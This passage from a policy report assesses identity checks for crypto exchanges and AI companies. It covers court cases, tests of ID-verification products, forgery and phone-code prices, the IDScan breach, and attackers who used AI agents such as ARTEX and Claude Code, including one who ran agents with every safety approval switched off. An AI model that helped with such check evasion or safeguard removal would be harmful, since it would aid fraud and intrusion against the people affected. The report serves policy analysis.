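The IRS's announcement of Zhong's sentence doesn't mention this payment or say how agents first identified him, so the story is less certain than the details of the Twitter and Bitfinex cases. But it fits the official account. NewsBTC says that the IRS contacted the police in Athens, Georgia, where Zhong lived, and the IRS thanks the same police in its announcement. They already knew him because in 2019 he had reported the theft of a briefcase containing $400,000 in cash, according to Fortune (2023).

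In November 2021, agents searched his house and found 50,491 bitcoins in an underfloor safe and on a small computer in a popcorn tin. He later surrendered about 1,000 more. A judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison.

If NewsBTC is right, Zhong is a very clear example of an inconsistent misuser, and the exchange's identity record was decisive. But a payment in 2019 could expose a theft in 2012 only because the ledger is permanent, and anyone could still read every transaction in between. AI companies and compute providers don't keep logs forever, and the two years of record-keeping in the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have been too short for a case like Zhong's.

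### The administrators of Wall Street Market

Investigators used no exchange's identity records to find the three men accused of running Wall Street Market, one of the darknet markets in the Chainalysis audit. The Justice Department's May 2019 complaint describes a different mistake by each man. Dutch and German police had already copied the market's servers, so they could see when administrators logged in and from which IP addresses.

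Tibo Lousee used a VPN that occasionally disconnected, exposing his real IP address. The address belonged to a mobile internet stick, a small modem that plugs into a computer. The stick was registered under a name police suspected was fake, so the telecom company's customer record didn't identify its user. German police instead tracked the stick electronically in early 2019 and found that somebody was using it at Lousee's home and office.

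Jonathan Kalla's VPN concealed him better, but police noticed that someone connected to it from his home at about the same times an administrator used it to log in to the market. The home connection was in his mother's name. This evidence was only circumstantial, but Kalla confessed after his arrest.

Klaus-Martin Frost reused an encryption key. Many darknet users protect their messages with PGP software, which gives each user a practically unique public key that others need in order to write to them. The administrator "TheOne" had the same public key as "dudebuy", a customer of Hansa Market, whose server police had seized in 2017. Hansa's records listed a bitcoin wallet for dudebuy's refunds.

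Coins from that wallet had gone through a mixer and then, in October 2016, paid for services at a marketing company. The payment processor recorded the buyer's name as "Martin Frost", with an email address that contained his full name. A US postal inspector reported following the coins through the mixer by "thorough analysis", but the complaint doesn't explain the method or give an error rate.

The payment firm seems to have done little to check Frost's identity. He probably just typed in his details, and nothing in the complaint suggests that anyone asked him for a document. The record was still useful because investigators could connect it to the key and the wallet. An AI company's ordinary billing records might be just as useful against a customer who gives their real details.

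In these four cases, exchange records contained the names of five people (Sheppard, Fazeli, Lichtenstein, Morgan and Zhong), all of whom had given their real names. No exchange in these cases identified anyone who had signed up under a false name.

### Naming thieves, arresting them and recovering the money

In the largest thefts, the FBI has named a culprit within days, arrested nobody and recovered only part of the money. In February 2025 hackers stole about $1.4 billion from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai, and the FBI blamed North Korea within a week. In late October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest exchange. Radcliffe reports in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* that the theft happened on or about 29 October and that the FBI blamed North Korea on 31 October.

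| Theft | Time until investigators named a culprit | Arrest or conviction | Stolen funds secured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silk Road, 2012 (Zhong) | At most nine years | Yes | About 96% seized or surrendered |
| Bitfinex, 2016 | Five and a half years | Yes | 79% seized |
| Bybit, 2025 | Less than a week | None announced | About 4% frozen after two months |
| Binance, 2026 | Two days | None announced | About 43% frozen after two weeks |

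The two cases that took longest, those of Zhong and Lichtenstein, ended in convictions and the recovery of most of the coins. Both men had kept most of what they stole in wallets they controlled, and both lived in the United States, where agents could search their homes or their online accounts. These circumstances explain the outcomes, not the length of the investigations.

"Naming" also means something different in the two kinds of case. In the North Korean thefts, the FBI named a state and a hacking group that it calls TraderTraitor. Investigators can recognise a group by its methods or wallets without identifying any of its members. Even identifying them would probably not lead to arrests, since North Korea is unlikely to hand them over.

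The figures for how much money investigators have secured from the Binance theft measure different things. Security experts initially said that about $3 billion had been frozen, which means the coins stay at an address or in an account but nobody can move them (Greig, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, 2026). By mid-November the official figure was more than $2.7 billion, of which a court order covered more than $1.2 billion (EconoTimes, *U.S. Court Authorizes Seizure or Restraint of More Than $1.2 Billion*, 2026). A week later prosecutors asked for the forfeiture of more than $1.1 billion, which would transfer ownership to the government (Justice Department, *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency*, 2026).

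Binance had recovered much less. On 2 December, The Korea Daily's *Binance hack recovery* (2026) described $28 million, about 0.4% of the theft, as the first major recovery. Binance says it has replaced all the stolen assets, according to Law360's *FBI Seizes $1.2B In Crypto Tied To Binance Heist*, but it used its own reserves, so this doesn't count as recovery.

The outcome for Bybit was worse. In April 2025 its chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that about 69% of the stolen funds were still traceable, 28% had "gone dark" and just under 4% were frozen. Investigators had therefore been unable to freeze most of the money they could trace.

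Freezing coins requires a business that can block them quickly, such as an exchange or the issuer of a coin tied to the dollar. The business doesn't need to know anybody's name. The US Secret Service said it began working with companies to freeze the Binance funds within minutes. That may be why much more of the money was frozen than after the Bybit theft. Several services replied that they were decentralised and couldn't block anyone.

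According to the tracing company Elliptic, the launderers used about 12,000 wallets on 11 blockchains and moved money to a new wallet every 25 seconds. Elliptic warned that one-off checks would not be enough, because a wallet could pass an exchange's screening and receive stolen money a few hours later. Elliptic co-founder Tom Robinson thought the movements were automated with human oversight, rather than carried out by an AI agent.

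Michael Barnhart, who tracks North Korean hackers for the security company DTEX, told Greig that TraderTraitor quickly passes stolen coins to Chinese money launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. The launderers then bear the risk that the coins will be frozen. If Barnhart is right, an exchange that checks the identity of whoever cashes out will at best find a launderer, because the people who planned the theft were never its customers. An AI company would have the same problem if someone bought access through a middleman.

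### Exchanges that did not check

Identity records can help investigators only if exchanges collect them. US authorities have penalised four large exchanges that went years without collecting them or that let customers get around the checks they had.

| Exchange | What was missing | Period | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| BitMEX | Customers needed only an email address | 2015 to 2020 | $100 million civil (2021) and $100 million criminal (2025) |
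| Binance | Many customers needed only an email address | 2017 to 2021 | More than $4.3 billion (2023) |
| KuCoin | No identity check was compulsory | 2017 to 2023 | Nearly $300 million (2025) |
| OKX | Americans could get past an official ban | 2018 to early 2024 | More than $504 million (2025) |

The penalties also covered other offences. Binance's, for example, included breaches of US sanctions, so they don't indicate what a missing identity check costs.

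BitMEX and its customers traded contracts that pay out according to the price of bitcoin. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) found that BitMEX had handled at least $209 million in transactions with darknet markets and unregistered mixing services, and had failed to report at least 588 suspicious transactions.

Binance failed on a larger scale. FinCEN found that it had failed to report more than 100,000 suspicious transactions, some of them connected to ransomware, child sexual abuse material and terrorist groups. Sheppard showed Binance his licence when many of its customers didn't have to. He may have done so to get a higher withdrawal limit, since Binance capped daily withdrawals for customers who gave only an email address.

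KuCoin introduced compulsory identity checks in July 2023, after learning it was under criminal investigation. At first the checks applied only to new customers, which left out millions of existing customers. Prosecutors said about 1.5 million registered users were in the United States.

OKX officially banned Americans starting in 2017, but its staff sometimes helped them get around the ban. In 2023 an employee advised a potential US customer to enter a random country, such as the United Arab Emirates, and a made-up ID number. An auditor who read only OKX's written policy would have seen the ban and a form asking for identification, but not that staff were helping customers evade them.

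Anybody could have discovered these failures in a few minutes by opening an account. BitMEX had advertised that customers didn't have to verify their real names, and KuCoin employees told people on social media that identity checks were optional. It was harder for prosecutors to prove that the exchanges had knowingly served Americans and so had to follow US law. To do this, they relied heavily on internal messages, including one in which a Binance compliance employee joked about putting up a banner to welcome people who were finding it hard to launder drug money.

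US authorities therefore took about five years to charge BitMEX's founders over a gap that any customer could see. A regulator of AI companies could find such gaps sooner by regularly opening test accounts. The regulator would still need some power over companies abroad, because all four exchanges had set up their main trading businesses outside the United States.

The penalties may also deter less than their size suggests. President Trump pardoned BitMEX and its founders in March 2025, and Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, that October.

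### Uneven rules between countries

A customer who doesn't want to show a passport can look for an exchange in a country that doesn't require one. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, has asked governments since 2019 to regulate crypto businesses much as they regulate banks. It cannot force them to, but it assesses their laws and publishes the results.

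In its June 2025 update, the task force rated only 40 of 138 jurisdictions "largely compliant" with its crypto standard, up from 32 a year earlier. Most of the others met it only partly or not at all. More jurisdictions, 99, had adopted or were adopting laws to implement the "travel rule", which requires exchanges to pass on the sender's and recipient's names with a transfer.

These figures count jurisdictions, not customers or money. If most trading takes place in the 40 that largely comply, a typical customer will face a proper check more than 29% of the time. But a money launderer needs only one country with weak rules and an exchange there that can handle the money. A country that has passed a law may also fail to enforce it.

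Know-your-customer rules for AI would start from a weaker position than the rules for crypto exchanges. The US rule of November 2026 applies to advanced chips under American export controls, so it has some reach into foreign data centres. A rule about chatbot accounts would not have that reach over a foreign company that had trained its own model.

### Why court files cannot give a catch rate

Court files contain only people whom investigators caught, so nearly everyone in them made a mistake. The cases therefore can't show whether most criminals eventually make one. For example, the files would not include someone who stole 50,000 bitcoins but never sent $800 to an exchange that could identify them.

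The court files can't show what share of offenders police caught, because they omit everyone who wasn't caught. Suppose the files contain 80 careless offenders and 20 sophisticated ones. If there were 100 careless offenders and 25 sophisticated ones in total, police caught 80% of each group. But the files would look the same if there were 2,000 sophisticated offenders and police caught only 1% of them.

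Large cases are also likely to be overrepresented, because prosecutors may have caught a higher proportion of big, careless thieves than of small ones. Bitfinex offered a reward of up to 5% of any funds recovered, potentially more than $400 million, and investigators were still working on the theft more than five years later. Nobody is likely to offer such a reward or investigate for that long when a customer launders a few hundred dollars, even if the trail is equally clear.

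The files also may not show which trace came first. Janczewski says the affidavit includes only the facts needed to justify the charges. An agent might start with an informant's tip and then write up a path along the ledger that leads to the same person. If that happens often, court files make identity records look more necessary than they were.

North Korea was responsible for almost 90% of the money lost to crypto hacks in 2026, according to Chainalysis figures that Greig reports. Court files about people like Sheppard therefore contain little information about most of that money, even if they fairly represent most individual offenders.

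The files are better evidence of how checks succeed and fail. The Bitfinex case is the most useful because the same two people used both real and false names over the same few years. Exchanges that had their real names could give them to investigators, while those with false names could only freeze what was left in the accounts. This comparison doesn't depend on how many other thieves got away, but other launderers might have bought better documents and answered the exchange's emails.

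## Tests and prices of identity checks

Court files omit people who passed an exchange's identity checks under a false name and were never caught. Researchers can fill part of that gap by posing as suspicious customers, because they then know about every attempt, including the successful ones. Other researchers have tested identity-check software on documents they knew were fake, or collected prices from the markets where people pay to get past a check.

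### Requests for anonymous companies

The largest experiment of this kind tested firms that set up companies for other people. Anyone who can buy a shell company without showing identification can hold money in its name, and investigators who trace the money will find only the company. International standards therefore require these firms to identify the real owner.

*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which researchers sent 7,146 emails to 3,773 such firms around the world in 2010 and 2011. The emails came from 21 invented consultants of various nationalities who wanted to limit their liability, pay less tax and keep their affairs confidential. Each consultant asked what a company would cost and which identity documents the firm needed. The researchers counted a firm as fully compliant if it required a certified copy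 of a photo ID, and partly compliant if it accepted an ordinary copy. They repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 emails.

| Outcome | 2010–11, all emails | 2010–11, replies only | 2020–21, all emails | 2020–21, replies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | – | 61.9% | – |
| Refused the business | 10.5% | 27% | 14.5% | 37% |
| Required certified photo ID | 9.7% | 25% | 5.6% | 14% |
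| Required an ordinary copy | 10.2% | 26% | 9.1% | 23% |
| Required no ID | 8.7% | 22% | 10.0% | 26% |

In the first round, firms asked for photo ID in about half of their replies and for a certified copy in only a quarter. Firms did worse in the second round, although governments had tightened their rules in between. The researchers are cautious about the decline because they searched harder for firms the second time and the industry had changed.

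A failure rate of 9% may sound tolerable, but a customer can keep writing to new firms. If each firm has an 8.7% chance of offering a company without ID, somebody who writes to 30 of them has about a 93% chance of at least one such offer:

1 − (1 − 0.087)³⁰ ≈ 0.93

The researchers also varied the emails at random to see what would make firms more careful. *Causes of Noncompliance with International Law* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2015) reports the results for 1,793 firms in 177 countries and another 1,722 in the United States. Mentioning international law had no significant effect. Firms were less likely to follow the rules when the customer offered to pay a premium. When the email suggested a risk of corruption, fewer firms replied and fewer asked for proper identification. Only a hint of terrorism or a mention of the US tax authority reduced offers of anonymous companies, and both reduced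 requests for ID. Firms worried about a customer seem to have dropped them without asking who they were, which kept the customer out of one firm but left no record for later investigators.

Anonymous companies were easier to find in rich countries than in offshore centres. In the first round, a customer had to approach about 10 firms, on average, in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, to find one that required no ID, compared with more than 25 in offshore centres. American firms seldom answered, but of their 660 replies, 274 offered a company without ID and 62 asked for it.

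Official assessments were a poor guide to how firms behaved. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) compared firms' behaviour with the grades that the Financial Action Task Force had given their countries on three relevant rules. The grades explained almost none of the variation between firms for two of the rules, and less than 4% for the third. The task force's ratings of countries' crypto rules could be just as poor a guide to how exchanges check customers' identities.

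The researchers never sent anyone a document, so the experiment measured whether firms ask for ID, not whether they can spot a fake. Some of the firms counted as compliant might have accepted a forged passport.

### What a phone number costs

The weakest common check is a code sent by text message, which a new user types in to prove they have a phone. Some businesses own racks of SIM cards and charge a fee to receive these codes for strangers. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index that tracks these fees daily for more than 500 platforms, including cryptocurrency exchanges.

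In the year to July 2025, phone verification for a fake account cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but 26 cents in the United States, 10 cents in Britain and 8 cents in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo ID. An identity check by the phone company can therefore make passing a check elsewhere many times more expensive, though even in Japan the average price was under $5.

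Cheap verifications don't always work. The researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts and succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller but more than 90% of the time with another. This was largely because the first seller used virtual numbers, which platforms have learned to recognise, while the second used physical SIM cards, which look like any other customer's. At the average American price, and without refunds, a 21% success rate would raise the cost per working account from 26 cents to about $1.24. The increase wouldn't bother someone who needs only one account, though it might bother someone who needs a hundred thousand.

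Banning the trade in one country seems to shift it to phone numbers from other countries. When Russia outlawed registering accounts for other people, sellers suspended verifications with Russian numbers in September 2025, but those operating from Russia kept selling foreign ones.

These prices cover only the phone step, not the cost of buying an exchange account that has already passed a document check.

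### Forged documents and live selfies

A typical remote identity check has three parts. Software checks whether a photographed document is genuine, then compares the portrait on the document with a selfie, and finally tests for "liveness", meaning that the selfie shows a real person in front of the camera and not a mask, printed photo or screen. The US Department of Homeland Security tested products for all three parts in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally, but did not name their makers.

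The document checkers did worst. The department tested seven of them with genuine documents from Maryland and California and fakes from its investigators' laboratory. Five accepted too many fakes to meet the department's minimum standard, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. One product rejected more than 97% of the genuine documents but accepted over 10% of the fakes, so a fake was at least three times as likely to pass as a genuine document. The best product accepted 0.88% of fakes, while a runner-up accepted 13.79% (Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*). The runner-up was the most convenient for honest users and rejected only 0.6% of genuine documents.

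The products did better at matching faces, and 10 of 16 met every minimum standard. But Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that the median product made 11 times as many false matches when the impostor was demographically similar to the document's owner. Only seven products kept these errors acceptably low.

Liveness checks fell in between. Of the twelve products that judged the selfie without asking the user to do anything, only one stopped enough attacks, letting through 1.7%. Of the six that made the user take part, three stopped enough, including one that let no attacks through (Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*). The product that let none through also turned away about 6% of real people.

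The selfie mainly protects against someone using another person's genuine document. It helps much less against a forged document with the forger's own portrait, because the face matches. Detecting that kind of forgery depends almost entirely on the document check, the part that did worst in the tests.

*From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026) describes an underground seller who charged about $15 for a realistic image of a passport or driving licence, and sold more than 10,000 of them before being arrested and pleading guilty. At that price, a forger would spend about $109 per success against the checker that accepts 13.79% of fakes, and about $1,700 against the best checker. These are rough estimates, which assume that the $15 forgeries are as good as the government's fakes and that each attempt has an independent chance of success. In practice, a fake that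 fails once may fail every time. Each failure also gives the company a photograph of somebody to watch for.

Researchers disagree about how much AI has helped forgers. Das and colleagues tested publicly available AI models on artificial ID cards of a kind the models had not seen, and the best missed more than 25% of the fakes when set to be strict. Vinogradov is more sceptical in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (2026). He had image generators produce documents and examined the results as a forensic expert would. The images looked right at first glance but lacked the textures that real printing methods and security inks leave. Vinogradov thinks underground sellers rely mostly on templates, perhaps taken from real or leaked documents, and use AI for details such as the portrait.

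Both could be right, because an expert who looks closely can see flaws that software misses in a phone photograph. Vinogradov chose a few examples to illustrate a point and didn't measure how many would pass a commercial check. Image generators may also have improved since January 2026. Detectors may do better or worse in real use than in published tests, because genuine documents are too sensitive to share and researchers have to train and test on artificial ones. *IDSPACE* (2026) warns that this difference between artificial and genuine documents can make evaluations unreliable.

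An identity check can read the chip in a modern passport instead of judging the document by its appearance. The chip holds data that the issuing government has signed cryptographically, and a forger can't produce that signature with an image editor. But many remote checks can't read chips, and not every document has one.

### Where a willing stand-in gets through

Most of these tests concern false documents. A stand-in is a real person who lends or sells their own identity, so everything they show is genuine. How much a stand-in helps a misuser depends on what the check ties to a person.

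| Check | What it ties to a real person | Evidence on getting past it | What a stand-in does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone and payment card | The SIM's subscriber, where phone companies check ID, and the bank's customer | 8 cents to $4.93 for a phone code, by country | Receives the code or lends the card |
| Document with live selfie | A name and a face at the moment of the check | About $15 for a forged document; the best checker accepted 0.88% of fakes | Passes the check, then hands over the account |
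| Company verification | A registered company, and its owners if somebody checks them | 22% to 26% of replies from company-formation firms required no ID | Acts as owner or director on paper |
| Vouching by a known institution | A continuing job, course or membership | No comparable prices or pass rates | Uses a real membership to get access for someone else |

A payment card is better evidence of identity than a phone number because a bank has usually checked who the account holder is. But the card identifies only the account holder, so a parent's card or a stolen one will work until somebody complains.

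Checking a document against a live selfie makes the stand-in appear in person at least once, but it can't reveal who uses the account afterwards. Accounts that have already passed are on sale. *SecuritySnack*, a survey of account sellers by the security company DomainTools, found one site that offered "real-name verified" accounts on a Chinese video platform, and others that advertised accounts at a cloud-computing company. A business can ask for another selfie at random moments, which would force the buyer to keep the stand-in available. That ought to raise the price, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

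Company verification can fail even when every record is accurate. A registry may correctly list a director who has never made a decision for the company and signs whatever the real owner sends. Some registries don't check their entries at all. Findley and colleagues found that the British registry listed an owner named Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". A compute provider that accepts a certificate of incorporation without checking the people behind the company learns little more than that someone paid to register it.

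With vouching, a university or established company confirms that the customer belongs to it and takes some responsibility for them. A stand-in then has more to lose than a stranger who sells a selfie, because the institution can dismiss or expel them. The institution also sees its members regularly, so it may notice when one starts requesting access for outsiders.

The closest evidence on vouching comes from company-formation firms, and it is discouraging. These firms are supposed to verify customers' identities on everyone else's behalf, but many never asked for a name they could check. They have little reason to be careful, because the customer pays them and they lose little if the company later proves to belong to a criminal. An institution that would lose its own access after vouching for the wrong person has a much stronger reason.

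Police may still be able to trace a buyer who uses a stand-in. If they get the stand-in's name, they can question that person, who may know the buyer or at least how the payment arrived. But if the buyer went through a middleman who sells accounts in bulk, the stand-in may know nothing useful.

### Honest customers who fail the check

The department's tests also measured how often checks reject genuine users. Four of the seven document checkers rejected too many genuine documents to meet the minimum standard, and three of the 16 face-matching products failed to match more than half of the genuine pairs. Even a product that met the minimum standard for liveness could reject 5% of real people, or 50,000 of a million honest customers. Many would pass on a second attempt, but allowing unlimited retries would also help forgers.

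A couple of the face-matching products failed to extract the portrait from the document more often for some demographic groups than for others, though most products rarely failed for anyone.

These figures leave out people who never start the check. Somebody without a current passport or licence can't pass, however good the software is. Vouching excludes people with no institution to vouch for them, such as independent researchers or the founders of a new company. Others will refuse because they don't want to give a copy of their passport to a company they have never heard of, a concern that was hard to dismiss after September 2026.

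### The IDScan breach

IDScan is a Louisiana company whose software checks identity documents for car-rental firms, cannabis shops, gun stores, banks and other businesses. On 31 August 2026, a source told the security journalist Brian Krebs about a new dark-web site selling scans of identity documents. The site advertised more than 153 million North American driving licences, over 10 million identity cards and at least 579,000 medical cards. The seller had offered Krebs's own licence as a free sample (Krebs (2026), in *FBI Probes Service Selling 153M+ Drivers Licenses*).

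Krebs traced the source using the timestamps on the images. Nine friends and relatives whose licences were on the site had been travelling on or very near the dates shown. Krebs's scan and his mother's were timestamped seconds apart, during a June 2025 trip when both handed their licences to the same car-rental clerk. Another victim had shown a licence at a cannabis shop that used IDScan. *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the company confirmed a breach in a notice dated 4 September but told search engines not to list the page.

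The number of people affected is disputed. The site seems to have held about as many records as it claimed, since a blank search returned 11.5 million pages of roughly 15 results each. But IDScan gave state authorities a preliminary estimate of 13 to 15 million people, according to *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach* (Whittaker, 2026). Both figures could be right if businesses scanned the same people many times, but each person would need ten or more licence records on average. IDScan did not explain its estimate and said it had not seen the full set of stolen data. The figure of more than 150 million is therefore safer to use as a count of scans than of people.

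The scans link each victim's name, home address and date of birth to a photograph, and victims can't undo that exposure by changing a password. Some scans belonged to senior American officials, including the defence secretary. The timestamps also show when people rented a car or bought cannabis, and possibly where they were.

The theft could weaken identity checks elsewhere too. Many records contained six images, showing the front and back of the licence in ordinary, infrared and ultraviolet light. These are an almost ideal reference for a forger copying the security features, and someone who wants to use another person's document has millions to choose from. A good liveness check would still stop many of these impostors, but a business that accepts an uploaded image without a selfie has very little protection. The site disappeared after Krebs's report. Nobody can tell how many copies its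 customers had bought, and it isn't clear whether anyone has used them to pass a check.

Criminals had also obtained images of customers' identity documents in 2025, by bribing customer-support agents who worked for the exchange Coinbase. In an opinion piece, *How KYC and AML laws fuel identity theft in the AI age*, Geudens (2026) argues from such cases that compulsory checks create the collections that identity thieves need. The argument fits Coinbase better than IDScan, because many of IDScan's scans came from car rentals and shops and had nothing to do with money-laundering laws. But under a KYC rule for AI, more businesses would be holding such images or paying someone else to hold them.

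### Keeping less data

The simplest remedy is to delete the scan once the check is over. IDScan says the hackers had access from April to September 2026, though the sellers claimed to have been copying data for more than a year. If IDScan is right, the scan of Krebs's licence was still in storage at least nine months after the rental it was needed for. According to *Lawmakers warn ID verification companies to bolster security after September hack* (Smalley, 2026), Krebs has since found more than two dozen verification companies that store scans, often by default, and says their business clients often have to pay extra to prevent it. Six members of Congress wrote to several of these companies in November, asking them to collect, share and store as little personal information as possible.

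European and American rules make banks keep customers' identifying details for five years after the relationship ends, though Geudens notes that neither set of rules requires a passport scan or selfie in every case. A business could therefore keep the name, the document number and a note of how it checked them, and delete the images. Investigators would still have the customer's name, but they would lose stronger evidence, such as the photo of Mason Sheppard holding his licence.

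Another option is to replace stored images with encrypted vaults or tokens, which McConvey (2026) raises in *IDScan confirms breach after 170M identity documents put up for sale*. A token is a random reference number that the identity company can match to a person. The business that needs the check keeps only the token, so thieves who break into the business get nothing useful. But the identity company's own store, like the one IDScan held, becomes a more valuable target.

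Cryptographic proofs could go further, using the same kind of mathematics that lets a Tornado Cash user prove a deposit without revealing which one. Suppose a government puts a signed digital credential on Alice's phone, containing a secret number s. When she opens an account with company X, the phone computes a tag

t = H(s, X)

where H is a hash function. The phone sends t with a zero-knowledge proof that s comes from a valid credential. The company learns that a real person with a valid document is signing up, but not her name. If it bans her and she tries again, the same tag appears. Another company, Y, would see a different tag, so the two can't compare notes about her.

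This proof would be enough to enforce a ban or limit people to one account each, but it wouldn't give police a name, which is the main purpose of most KYC rules. The phone could also send Alice's name, encrypted so that only a court or another outside body could read it, but people would then have to trust whoever holds the key. A willing stand-in defeats the proof as easily as it defeats the selfie check, because Alice can open the account with her own credential and give someone else the password.

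## How people who misused AI got access and how they were found

People who misused AI in 2025 and 2026 got access in at least five ways: through ordinary accounts, false accounts created in bulk, stolen credentials, resellers and open-weight models. An AI company that required a passport from every customer would often have checked someone other than the misuser. It would have had the victim's passport if the access was stolen, or the reseller's if it was resold. It would not have checked people who ran a downloaded model, because they would not have been its customers.

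### The attacks on South Korean banks

In autumn 2026, somebody used AI to break into several South Korean financial companies and left the evidence on open servers. The break-ins came to light on 30 September. By 6 October, at least seven institutions had reportedly exposed the data of at least 68,000 people (Smalley, 2026, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*). The data included names, phone numbers, incomes and borrowing histories. Yegaram Savings Bank reported about 40,000 victims, Shinhan Bank about 25,000 and KB Kookmin Bank 119.

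The attacker used ARTEX, a free program for penetration testing, which means breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. A Chinese security engineer had published it that summer on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, and AI agents turn it into commands and carry them out. ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so the user must connect it to an outside company's model, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026).

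The US security company CrowdStrike published its investigation on 7 October, a week after the first reports, as CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). Coker (2026), in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*, gives the fullest account of how the investigators worked:

1. They linked the attacks to a single IP address.
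2. The server at that address was running ARTEX. It also had an open directory, a folder that anyone on the internet could read. In it was a document for Claude Code, Anthropic's program for AI-assisted coding, with instructions in Chinese for penetration testing.
3. The document mentioned another IP address, in Hong Kong. CrowdStrike concluded that this was the attacker's main server.
4. The Hong Kong server had more open directories, which held ARTEX settings, Claude Code's memory files and the histories of the attacker's AI sessions.
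5. In one of those sessions, the user had asked for a CV as a security researcher and supplied personal details to put in it.

The details included an age of 26, a Telegram account, and a university and home city, both in Guangdong province. The attacker had also asked Claude where people usually sell stolen Korean data.

CrowdStrike thinks the details in the CV are probably the attacker's own, but its "moderate confidence" applied only to the judgement that the attacker spoke Chinese and wanted money. People sometimes write CVs for friends or put false details in their own. Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026) reported that a man who answered a phone number CrowdStrike had published said he knew nothing about the matter. The day after CrowdStrike's report, The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks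 on S. Korean banks* (2026) noted that the attacker's identity was still unconfirmed.

It is also unclear how many of the break-ins this person carried out. Korean authorities had found 33 IP addresses by 6 October. Regulators later confirmed incidents at 16 companies, affecting roughly 100,000 people, but other hackers may have carried out some of these incidents.

The attacker doesn't seem to have been very skilled. Asked what AI had enabled the attacker to do, Adam Meyers, who oversees the CrowdStrike team, replied, "All of it" (Moon (2026), in *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*). The tools found and exploited flaws in websites to reach the databases behind them. The banks had made this easier by neglecting secondary systems, such as a service where loan brokers checked on applications. If AI lets people with little skill carry out attacks like these, more attackers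 may be too inexperienced to cover their tracks. That is only a guess from one case, though, and Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, reports that both criminals and government hackers use ARTEX.

### Whether an identity check would have helped the banks

How much an identity check could have covered depends partly on which companies the attacker dealt with. Using Claude Code doesn't always mean using Claude, because the program runs on the user's own computer and can be connected to another company's model. CrowdStrike found that ARTEX mainly used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and that some of the Claude Code sessions used GLM-5.3, from China's Zhipu AI, or Grok 4.6, from the American company xAI. Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) notes that the published findings don't identify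 the model used in the other sessions. A passport check at Anthropic might therefore have covered some of the attacker's activity, or none.

CrowdStrike thinks the attacker probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller. If so, even a thorough customer check by DeepSeek might have identified only the reseller.

A check by a hosting company might have been more useful. If the attacker rented the two servers they controlled, someone had a customer record. A similar record from a cloud company helped connect Ilya Lichtenstein to the Bitfinex money. But the main server was in Hong Kong, and the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have applied only to US providers and their foreign resellers. A rule for large AI training jobs would not have covered these servers either, because they only needed to run ARTEX and pass requests to models running elsewhere.

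Avis (2026), in *Papers at the Front Door*, argues that no identity register would have helped investigators more, because the attacker was "hiding behind nothing at all". The open folders did give investigators more than a customer file normally would, including the attacker's plans, but they yielded a profile rather than the name police need. A verified customer record could have confirmed CrowdStrike's guess or cleared the person it points to. Avis is also too quick to say that the attacker wasn't hiding, since a reseller and a server in Hong Kong provide some cover, even if the attacker used them for other reasons.

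### Accounts at AI companies

When somebody misuses a model through an account with its maker, the maker has the best view of what happened. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. The criminal scanned the internet for vulnerable devices and picked targets from the results. Claude gave advice and carried out parts of the attacks. Anthropic's investigators connected the attacks across several industries, which would have been hard for any single victim to do.

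A company that sees this much may still not know who the user is. An identity record would help most in this case, because the company could give police the name along with the evidence. The name would be much less useful if the criminal had used one of the $15 forged documents or a paid stand-in.

In other cases, outsiders discovered the misuse first. In July 2025 the South Korean security company Genians detected phishing emails from hackers posing as a South Korean defence institution. According to Genians' *AI-Driven Deepfake-Based Military ID Forgery APT Campaign*, the hackers had used ChatGPT to help make a fake military identity card. Lee (2025) describes them in *North Korean hackers used ChatGPT to help forge deepfake ID* as a suspected North Korean state group. A customer record at OpenAI would have helped only if somebody had then matched the image of the card to an account. Even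 a match might not have identified the hackers, because a state's hackers can probably find someone else's name to use.

Two more cases came to light in the same way as the Korean one:

- In June 2026, researchers at the security company Hunt.io were following the control servers of a known piece of malware when they found an open directory. It held victims' source code, attack scripts and logs from a campaign against government and financial systems in four countries. The operators had used Claude Code and DeepSeek, according to *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026).
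- CloudSEK, another security company, found the entire working folder of a Chinese-speaking criminal who was stealing from cryptocurrency businesses and attacking vulnerable systems across the internet. The criminal ran Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and two open-source agents with every safety approval switched off, and gave them orders over Telegram.

Commercial AI tools usually need an account, but either operator could have bought or stolen the access, or connected the tools to other models, so neither case is necessarily misuse of an ordinary account. Finding an operator's files doesn't necessarily reveal who opened the account.

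### False accounts in bulk

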